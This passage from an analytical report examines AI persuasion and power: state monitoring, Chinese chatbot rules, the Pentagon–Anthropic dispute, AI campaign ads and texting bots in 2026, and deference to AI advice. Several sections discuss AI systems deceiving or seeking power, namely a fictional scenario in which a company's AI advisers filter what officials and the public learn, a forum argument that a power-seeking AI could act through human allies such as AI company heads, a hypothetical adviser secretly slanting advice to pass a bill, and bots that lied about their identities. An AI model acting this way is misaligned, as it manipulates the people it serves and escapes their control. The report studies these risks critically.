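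The commercial monitoring systems that Ohlberg describes need to predict only which topics will grow, which is easier than predicting what an individual will do. They alert officials when criticism of, say, a hospital begins to spread, so that someone can answer it, drown it out or delete it.

The best evidence that government use of AI affects protest concerns facial recognition. In 2023 Martin Beraja and colleagues reported that Chinese local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Facial recognition mainly helps police identify people who are already at a protest. The result therefore supports the idea that surveillance deters protest, but not the idea that software can predict who will protest.

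Predicting individual dissent is hard because organisers are rare. Let b be the share of the population who will organise a protest, s the share of those organisers whom a system flags, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who really are organisers is then

(s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a city of 1 million people has 100 future organisers, and a system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 organisers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are organisers. This hypothetical system is far more accurate than the models of individual behaviour described earlier in this report.

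A repressive government can get results from a prediction system that is usually wrong. Detaining the wrong person does great harm, whereas a charity that contacts the wrong person loses only a few pence. But the government may not mind the harm, because arbitrary punishment can also frighten people into staying at home.

A threat works best when the government can find out who disobeyed, so surveillance makes threats more credible, whereas knowing about individuals adds little to persuasion. Fear can also last as long as the surveillance does, while most of the effect of a conversation with an AI system fades within months. Fear makes persuasion harder to measure too, because people in a country where criticism is dangerous may say in surveys that they support the government whether or not its propaganda has convinced them.

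### Pressure on suppliers

A government can tell the suppliers of popular chatbots how the chatbots should behave, instead of competing with them. China does this by law. Pan and Xu explain that rules introduced in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or incites people to overturn the socialist system. Suppliers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed registration.

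Teams from the internet regulator have also tested the models afterwards to see whether they respond acceptably to sensitive political questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of political content. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect, and it refused far fewer questions than the later Chinese models. The rules may have made a difference, but one early model with academic origins is weak evidence.

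The US government has mostly used its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example of an ideology that distorts answers is diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters can reasonably say that a government should not pay for biased tools, and the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. Critics reply that a president who decides which ideas count as bias is not being neutral, and that suppliers may change their public models to keep government business.

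A supplier can avoid that by building a separate model for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. It is unclear whether the order has changed what any chatbot tells the public.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The sharpest conflict between a democratic government and an AI supplier began over weapons and surveillance, not persuasion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance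 of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

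The government argues that the armed forces cannot depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that such a say creates uncertainty about a tool that missions may depend on. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted.

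Anthropic replies that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, that existing law was written without anticipating the surveillance AI makes possible, and that the government punished it for saying so in public. Anthropic's limits on Claude's use existed only in the contract, and it could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

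The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the penalties were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. It accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but noted the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, 2 to 1, in a separate case under a different procurement law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's view that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

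On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

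### How far can a state command its suppliers?

China's government has much more direct control over what its suppliers' models say than the American government does. It can keep a chatbot off the market until the company complies, and then test it for acceptable answers. An American company can sell a chatbot whose answers infuriate the president, although it may lose government contracts. Anthropic publicly refused a government demand, sued and won in one court, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. A Chinese company would have little hope of selling such a chatbot or challenging its government in this way.

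But a democratic government can put severe pressure on a company long before the courts reach a final decision. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Other suppliers will have noticed, and some may now give in without a public dispute, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

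Competition between suppliers helps protect the public from a biased chatbot because users can switch to another, but it offers less protection here because a government can also switch to avoid one company's limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal is therefore more likely to delay a government than to stop it, unless competitors also refuse or the law forbids the use.

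China's control also has limits. The government relies on companies to turn vague political rules into working filters, and companies have reason to block too much because they can be penalized for a forbidden answer. The government also has little control over foreign suppliers. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI made the request public.

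## Has AI persuasion changed the outcome of real campaigns?

Nobody has shown that AI persuasion decided a real election. In the 2026 US midterms, the party that spent the most on AI-made advertising lost badly, and few voters replied to chatbots that texted them. These results make a very large effect unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Companies had begun selling such tools to campaigns before the midterms. In 2024 Matt Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, used a telephone bot that introduced itself as "Ashley, an artificial intelligence volunteer". Diemer wanted the bot to speak in his own voice, but its maker, Civox, urged him to pick a clearly artificial one. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024) reports that some campaigns were more willing to buy AI for chores such as organising email lists.

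### Advertisements made with AI

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 elections, according to a figure Tadepalli takes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this is more than 3,000 times the sum for 2024, which would put the 2024 total below $63,000.

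The true figure for 2026 is surely higher. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) said in September that it finds AI-made advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. All three methods can miss an advertisement that looks ordinary and has no disclaimer. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in which more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer.

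Even so, the AI-made advertisements that researchers identified made up only 1.6% to 2.7% of advertising spending in the 2026 midterms, depending on which total one uses. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put the total at over $7 billion by late October. Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026) reports that the tracking firm AdImpact counted more than $12 billion for the whole cycle.

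Republicans were responsible for about 90% of the AI-generated political advertisements, measured by spending according to Tadepalli and by number according to Deck. They then suffered heavy losses, and campaigns acknowledged that the advertisements had not been very effective. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, a Democrat, won the Senate race in Texas although he was one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, fabricated videos of people doing or saying things they never did.

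Talarico's win is weak evidence about deepfakes in particular. According to the Wesleyan figures, the Republican side paid for about 70% of the $185 million of advertising in that race between 28 September and 25 October, so Talarico also won against a lot of ordinary advertising. Republicans lost nationally too, although they outspent Democrats on advertisements for the first time in over a decade, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). Their defeat is no more evidence that AI-made advertisements don't work than that advertisements in general don't.

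Advertisements are also a poor test of the persuasive ability researchers have measured. AI makes a video cheaper to produce, but the viewer still can't argue with it. The AI systems that beat champion debaters did so by answering people with many factual claims, more than would fit in a 30-second advertisement.

Democrats mostly avoided AI-made ads and attacked Republicans for using them. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP’s AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026), they presented the ads as typical of a party that could not be trusted. It's unclear whether this won any votes. Persuasion experiments usually leave out such replies because each participant hears from only one side.

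### Chatbots that text voters

Chatbots that text voters are closer to the experiments because they can answer objections. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports that a person usually writes the first message and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. The chatbot draws on campaign-approved material, such as the candidate's website and past remarks, and records what the voter cares about for use in later messages.

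Some candidates who dislike AI used it anyway. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI" and had proposed limits on new data centres. He used the chatbots because he wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell the service. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections) hired a company called Convos to text more than 1 million voters. Deseret News (2026) reports that the texts led to over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, or about one for every hundred voters.

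Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and that 5% to 10% of people reply. It also said it had held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is only about 1% of the number of texts. Both figures could be true if the company sent several texts to each person or counted only longer exchanges as conversations. It said 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, which would be 12,500 to 50,000 people if each text went to a different person.

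One campaign reported a much lower reply rate of 1.7% among the voters it targeted, according to Tadepalli, who cites CBS News. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

These numbers can measure how many people talked to a chatbot, but not whether the conversation changed their votes. To find that out, a campaign would have to choose a random group of voters not to contact and compare them with the rest. People who answer a political text probably differ from those who ignore it. Many may already support the candidate, and others may reply only to complain.

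The number of political texts voters receive helps explain why so few reply. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told NPR that she sometimes got five a day and had no idea who was behind them. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. She doubted that AI was best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". Cheap chatbots could make this worse by letting campaigns send more texts, which would give voters more reason to ignore all of them.

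The format may also make the chatbots less persuasive. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, said that its bots start with a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. AI systems lost their advantage over coached debaters when researchers slowed the systems down and shortened their replies, so the Convos bots may lack that advantage if their later replies are also short.

### What a 1.7% reply rate is worth

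In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message. In a real campaign, as with covert steering, the shift in the targeted group equals the share of its voters who reply multiplied by the average effect on those who do.

In the first two experiments of the expert study, AI systems moved opinion by 13.9 points. With a reply rate of 1.7%, the average shift across everyone contacted is 0.017 × 13.9, or about 0.24 points. The effect in the study shrank to roughly a seventh after five to ten months, which would leave about 0.03 points.

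Even 0.24 points is probably too high. It assumes that everyone who replied had a full conversation, although most of them soon stopped. If only 15% had a full conversation and the others were unaffected, the shift falls to about 0.04 points, before allowing for any fading of the effect. The experiments also measured opinions about policies on a 100-point scale, and people may change their vote less readily than their rating of a policy.

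Suppose, generously, that a 0.24-point shift in opinion adds 0.24 percentage points to a candidate's vote share. A campaign that texts 1 million people who all vote would gain about 2,400 votes. That could decide a very close race, but the gain would be only about 340 votes if six-sevenths of the effect had faded by election day.

A more persuasive chatbot can't do much to make up for a low reply rate. Even if a chatbot won over everyone who replied, support in the targeted group would rise by at most 1.7 percentage points. A chatbot no better than today's would achieve almost as much if 12% of people replied. Simon argues that getting people's attention is difficult and that changing their existing views is harder still. The difficulty of getting attention clearly applies to campaigns that approach strangers.

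Campaigns can get more from the same number of replies by asking people to act instead of trying to change their minds. In the petition experiments, AI systems gained their extra signatures mostly from people who already agreed with the cause. Supporters may also be more likely to answer a text. A chatbot that reminds them to vor asks them for money could be worth its cost even if it never wins over an opponent.

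### Is the effect missing or just hard to see?

Tadepalli argues that AI's success in experiments does not carry over to real life. In one such experiment, AI systems talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and changed support for the candidates several times more than typical political advertisements do. Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use similar systems, and Tadepalli thinks the effects should be visible by now if the systems worked as well outside experiments.

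Tadepalli's main evidence is that Republicans, who used AI most, did worse in the midterms than the polls predicted. He cites a Washington Post report that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had won people over late in the campaign, the polls would have missed part of the swing, and Republicans should have done better than predicted.

This comparison can only detect large effects. Polls are often wrong by several points for other reasons, such as bad guesses about who will vote, and a shift of 0.24 points is about a seventeenth of the error in 2026. The final polls would also already reflect any persuasion that happened before them. Republicans might have lost by more without AI, but no poll can settle that because there was no second election in which they didn't use it.

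But the polls are evidence against the more dramatic fears. If AI had won Republicans five points that the polls missed, the other polling errors would together have had to understate Democrats by nine points, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli also looks beyond elections, noting that foreign influence operations that use AI have mostly failed to find an audience. In the United States, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a comment from an unknown account changes anyone's mind. He is probably right, but he offers no measurement of the accounts' effect, and a short comment from a stranger is very different from the conversations in the experiments.

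Some campaigns may have won close races with AI persuasion and kept it secret. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients don't like to talk about using it, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react. But a company with good evidence that its product wins votes would have a strong incentive to publish that evidence, with the client's name removed if necessary.

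A large campaign could test its own messages by texting a random half of its list and later checking public records to see who had voted, as researchers did with Facebook's voting notice. At a turnout of about 50%, it would need roughly 700,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 points. The list in Wisconsin, with more than a million voters, was nearly long enough. Such a trial could measure only turnout, because the records don't show whom people voted for.

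In the largest field test outside politics, the prescription trials, an AI agent's best message got more patients to click a link than the standard message did. But those patients had a reason to open a message about their own medicine, and clicking took only a second. People have no such reason to open a text from a candidate they have never heard of, and acting on it takes longer.

Linch gives more weight to the weak effects in ordinary life than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense. Tadepalli goes further and concludes that persuasion in experiments does not translate to the real world. The evidence does not quite support that conclusion, because it shows that campaigns have had trouble getting people to listen but includes very little about what happens to voters who do listen.

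People who agree to take part in a study may also be unusually easy to persuade. Tadepalli suggests that their willingness to discuss an issue is a sign that they don't hold firm views on it, and that they trust the AI system by default. The second suggestion fits what Party said about not knowing who was texting her. If Tadepalli is right, the effect on voters who reply to a text would be smaller than 13.9 points, and improving the reply rate would help less than the formula implies.

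### When people start the conversation themselves

Researchers in Zurich covertly used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to Linch, the accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's real users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, hired raters compared GPT-4o's written arguments with those of forum users and placed it at about the 78th percentile.

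The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Part of its success may have come from lying, since the accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Still, the people the accounts persuaded were not paid participants, and had gone looking for someone to argue with. The experiment therefore supports the view that attention is what campaigns lack.

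Far more people might hear an AI system's arguments if they asked for them. In the two surveys mentioned earlier, 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information. The table applies the same formula to those shares, on the assumption that every conversation is as persuasive as those in the expert study and that they all argue for the same side.

| Who takes part | Share of the group | Shift at first (points) | Shift if a seventh lasts (points) |
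|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted voters who reply to a text | 1.7% | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Adults who ask AI about the election, low estimate | 8% | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| Adults who ask AI about the election, high estimate | 40% | 5.6 | 0.8 |

The last two rows describe what could happen, not what happens now. Popular chatbots rarely tell people how to vote, and people who ask about an election may only want to know when or where to vote. They may also consult several chatbots with different leanings. People who choose to use an assistant may seldom bring up the subject a campaigner cares about, as the eight-week test of covert steering found.

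Many people also read AI's answers without opening a chatbot. Gehrke notes in *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* that AI-written answers now appear above the links in search results and often fill the first screen of a phone. In 2024, 44% of voters searched Google for information before voting. These answers reach many more people than a campaign's chatbot, but each is a single short text, which is usually less persuasive than a conversation.

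Campaigners can't write chatbots' answers, but they may be able to influence the sources those answers draw on. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of chatbots' answers to repeated questions about the parties' economic policies. The chatbots explained the Republican case more coherently than the Democratic one. The study's explanation was that models reproduce a message more clearly when a party repeats it consistently in its own material, official records and the news. If so, parties with a consistent message and plenty of published material have an advantage that they don't need to buy from an AI company.

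It is unclear whether chatbots' answers about candidates change how people vote. Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money on the 2026 primary for governor of California and finished third, just short of a place in the general election. The local news site Stocktonia reports on a case study, shared with NOTUS, that attributes his loss partly to the unflattering answers chatbots gave about him. But chatbots rely heavily on news coverage, so voters who never used one could have formed the same impression from the news. To separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the news, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the chatbots' answers.

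## Could control over behaviour become lasting and hard to reverse?

Persuasion alone is unlikely to give anyone lasting control over a society, because its effects fade and rivals can counter it. It would be more dangerous if the persuader also controlled most sources of information, or had machines to do the work that now requires people's cooperation. Slanted advice to officials could matter sooner, since it has to sway only a few people.

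### A loop that feeds itself

In the catastrophic scenario, a company or government uses AI to influence what people buy, believe and vote for. This brings it money, data and favourable laws, which it uses to gain more influence. It persuades the people who would object, divides them, or stops needing them, until nobody can reverse the process.

There is good evidence that influence over people's behaviour can bring in money. People were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book when using a chatbot told to promote those books as when using a search page. The evidence that influence can bring favourable laws is much weaker, since nobody has shown that AI persuasion decided a real election.

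Turning money and data back into influence is also not easy. Data from tens of thousands of conversations made leading commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. Money buys reach more easily, through advertising or by acquiring a product people already use.

A simple formula gives the condition for the loop to work. Let A be an actor's lead in influence over its rivals. Let g be the share of that lead that it can turn into extra influence within a year, and d the share it loses as opinions drift back and rivals catch up. Then

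next year's lead = A × (1 + g − d)

An actor's lead grows only if the share it gains each year (g) is larger than the share it loses (d). In the expert study, AI's effect on opinion shrank by about 85% within five to ten months. If d is 0.85 and g is a generous 0.3, a lead of 10 points shrinks to 4.5 after one year and 2 after two. If the actor could cut d to 0.1 by repeating its message every day and keeping rivals from being heard, the same lead would grow to 12 points after one year and 14.4 after two, and would double in under four. Nobody has measured g for AI persuasion, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that silencing rivals would help a would-be ruler more than a better chatbot would.

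The biggest uncertainty is what would happen to the people who object. AI systems can win over many opponents in a single conversation, but probably not for long. Kunievsky's model suggests that dividing the public may be easier than converting it, but the model leaves out the possibility that people who disagree about an issue such as rent control could still unite against the elite.

### How much of the danger comes from persuasion?

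Rose Hadshar's profile of extreme power concentration for 80,000 Hours describes three processes that could reinforce one another: small groups seize institutions with the help of AI, a few actors become rich enough to bypass institutions, and most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together. Hadshar, who works at the research organisation Forethought, lists persuasion campaigns as one of four possible causes of the third process, along with biased AI advisers, secrecy and the speed of AI progress. The profile gives no figure for how much of the danger comes from persuasion.

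Automated labour matters more in this account. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Workers and soldiers can refuse to cooperate, which limits what a small group can do against everyone else's wishes. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar called the loss of this leverage "the main generator" of the worry. She also said she would worry about moderate concentration of power, but not the extreme kind, if AI stopped improving.

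The profile includes a fictional scenario in which a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. Fear of China leads the US government to put all AI development under a secret council, and Apex supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a competitor 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse, and members of the public who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger serves the national interest, so the proposal fails. By 2035, the companies' executives could seize control openly but don't need to, because their systems draft most proposals and filter what everyone else learns.

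Persuasion matters in this story, but it works because automation has already made the companies indispensable. The people it misleads have also asked for advice, so the companies don't have to win their attention, which most campaigns fail to do.

Hadshar expects such power to last for reasons that have even less to do with persuasion. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. A single world power would have no rivals to conquer or outperform it, as rivals conquered Nazi Germany and outperformed the Soviet Union. Hadshar told Qureshi that even if several powers survived, they might use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing the world's resources between them, though this may not be technically possible.

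Most of this argument could therefore hold even if there is a low limit to how well persuasion can work, but it is much weaker if machines will not replace most workers and soldiers.

### Advice to the people who decide

A supplier could also gain power through the advice its models give to ministers, judges and legislators. It would need to persuade only a few people, and they would seek out the advice themselves.

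Politicians have always depended on others to sort information for them, including the staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks listed in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026). These advisers have different loyalties and often contradict one another, whereas a single model could advise a minister, the minister's opponents and the journalists who report on both. Some ministers already use chatbots to organise information and structure their ideas, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, which cites a study by Lithuania's public broadcaster.

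*Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that some AI models tended to recommend escalating a conflict and others calming it. All eight models recommended escalation more often to the United States, Britain and France than to China. Newer models have replaced these, and there is no sign that anyone intended the differences. But a government that changed supplier could have received different advice about a crisis without knowing why.

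#### How far people defer to AI

People follow a lot of AI advice, including bad advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. People may overstate how much advice they take, but 75% is still high for a single conversation.

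*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for letting AI do one's reasoning. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people in the experiments got about 46% of answers right on their own, 71% when an AI system gave them the correct answer, and 31% when it gave them a wrong one. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 15, so people do better with the system as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time (15 divided by 40). Relying on it is usually sensible, so it is hard to guard against the occasional slanted answer.

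AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

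Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, those with AI got 17% right instead of 10% and asked for its advice slightly less often. Marcoccia and colleagues then displayed the advice automatically, and people still almost never declined to answer. Answering film trivia is very different from governing, but a minister who can't say "we don't know yet" may make an irreversible decision too early.

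Training seems to make people more careful with AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice and a chance to change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. When the AI advice was wrong and people could check the answer themselves, the comparison group followed the advice about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%.

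Both the public and the cadets were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, which is good evidence that people don't simply obey machines. Some may have rejected advice because they were confident in their own answer, rather than because they distrusted the AI system. The comparison between the groups is less reliable, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after three more years of experience with AI.

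Two other findings suggest that whether people defer depends on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, from Human-AI Coevolution, summarises a study in which people overrode an algorithm when the evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes.

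AI systems also tend to tell people what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, found that the model framed its advice to favour what the person was already inclined to do. An adviser like that may make a leader overconfident, but it doesn't give its supplier much control over what the leader wants.

#### A close vote

Even the cadets' low error rate could matter in a divided legislature. Suppose 52 of 100 members oppose a bill, and all of them consult the same AI adviser, which is secretly trying to get the bill passed. If 8% of the opponents follow its advice, as the cadets did, about four change sides and the bill passes by 52 to 48. At the public's rate of 18%, about nine would change sides.

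Parties, staff and public promises constrain real legislators, so they would probably change their vote less often than this. They are easier to sway on the technical details of a bill, where they may have no settled view and a few words can be worth billions to a company.

A supplier that slanted only a few answers would be hard to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people are more likely to miss errors made by a consistently accurate system than by an erratic one. An adviser that gives excellent answers to a thousand routine questions would therefore be well placed to mislead on one important question. An office that can no longer work without its adviser would also struggle to remove it, which is why *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) tells policymakers to keep the ability to do the work themselves.

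### Is slightly better persuasion enough?

The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is about an AI system that seeks power for itself, not a human campaigner who uses one. Its author had been arguing with a friend who compared power to an efficient market. The friend thought that people adapt to new tricks and push back, whereas a hacker can take over software in a minute.

The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities, so an AI system that was only slightly more persuasive could do the same through human allies. If success depends partly on luck, the system could back many allies and concentrate on those who make progress. The author thinks the heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and their products reach so many people. The author cites "AI psychosis", in which users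 have ruined their lives under the influence of a chatbot, as evidence that some people are already vulnerable.

One commenter doubted that AI would soon become superhuman at persuasion, because people evolved to be good at persuasion but not at mathematics. The contest with champion debaters has since weakened this objection, at least for typed argument. Another objection is that Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games, and that Daryl Davis used more than rational argument to get people to leave the Ku Klux Klan. This objection has held up better, because typed conversations with strangers reveal little about persuasion of that kind.

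Other commenters disagreed about who would benefit. One expected power to spread out, because more people would compete for it if AI made everyone persuasive. Another answered that the few who own the most expensive machines might still become far more powerful than everyone else. A third asked what an AI system would do with its power if it still needed people to keep civilisation running, and how this would differ from a chief executive imposing a set of values on everyone.

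The historical examples are better evidence that someone can seize power than that they can keep it. Napoleon ruled for about 15 years and Hitler for 12, and foreign armies ended both regimes. The state Lenin founded lasted longer, about seven decades. All three men also relied on soldiers and police, not only on persuasion, and they succeeded where a great many other ambitious people failed. Backing many allies would improve an AI system's chances, but each additional ally might expose the plan.

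The argument about company heads is harder to dismiss because, like the one about advice to officials, it requires influencing very few people, and these people control products that reach a billion others.

### Why kindly control would still be wrong

A company or government with this much influence might use it well, such as to encourage people to save money and get vaccinated. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still call those people unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom is the absence of *domination*, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten, but the master could order a beating at any time. In a later book, Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her but could withdraw his permission whenever he liked.

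Pettit counts manipulation as interference, but not offering honest reasons. A chatbot that argues openly, and that people can easily stop using, therefore does not put them under anyone's domination. But a supplier does dominate its users if they depend on its advice and it could secretly slant that advice without anyone being able to stop it, even if it never does so.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that power takes away little freedom if its holder is very unlikely to use it. That seems right about a trusted friend, but it is less reassuring about a company, whose owner, managers or chatbot instructions can change. For example, edits to Grok's system prompt changed its political answers within days.

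Good intentions might not change how a ruling elite treats public opinion. In Kunievsky's model, an elite that wants the best for everyone has the same reason to keep the public evenly divided as one that wants to enrich itself.

Well-meant control would also make it harder for a society to notice its own mistakes. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a group's majority can be right more often than its individual members. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one AI adviser that is right 90% of the time, each person is right more often than before, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time instead of 2%. When the adviser is wrong, they all agree with each other, so they have no reason to check.

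Real people read the same newspapers and copy their friends, so their errors are not independent, and a real majority would do worse than 98%. The adviser might also be right more than 98% of the time on factual questions. But on moral questions, there may be no known correct answers to test it against. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "value lock-in" for the danger that AI freezes today's moral and political views before people have time to improve them. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Victorians had become permanent policy. Many Victorians meant well, and later generations could correct those blind spots only because they were free to disagree.

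### If one actor controlled most channels

Users can choose between several chatbots or download an open-weight model, and no company or democratic government controls most of the channels through which people get information. China's government comes closest to such control within its own borders. Most reasons to doubt that AI persuasion could bring lasting control are strong today, but several would weaken if one actor controlled the main chatbots, search engines and feeds.

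The equalising argument would be weakened most. Rival campaigns cancel each other out only if they can reach the same people, so a rival with an excellent model but no audience can't offset another campaign.

People may also grow wary of AI systems, as voters have of political texts. Qureshi asked why anyone would believe an AI system's statements about the powerful. Hadshar replied that people learned which websites to trust rather than rejecting everything on the internet, and that events may soon move too fast for anyone to follow without AI. She conceded that blatant bias might drive people away from AI altogether, so she worries more about bias too subtle to make them stop using it. People would still be wary under a single controller, but their wariness would achieve less. Many Soviet citizens distrusted their newspapers, yet they could not learn from distrust alone what was true or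 how many others felt the same.

A more hopeful objection is that AI persuasion informs people, since it relies largely on factual claims, most of which are accurate. Voters who hear good arguments from several sides may well make better decisions. But a single controller could mislead people using only accurate claims by leaving out the inconvenient ones, and would face no opponent to supply them.

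Persuasive effects fade, but someone who controlled the channels of communication could renew them every day. The experiment with covert steering gave no sign that the effects of daily nudges would add up. If there is a low limit to how far people can be persuaded, controlling the channels would not in itself raise it, though the absence of opposing messages might.

Hadshar's strongest reason for hope is that almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now. They therefore have good reason to work together against it. But they would first have to recognise the danger and find one another, both through channels the controller owns.

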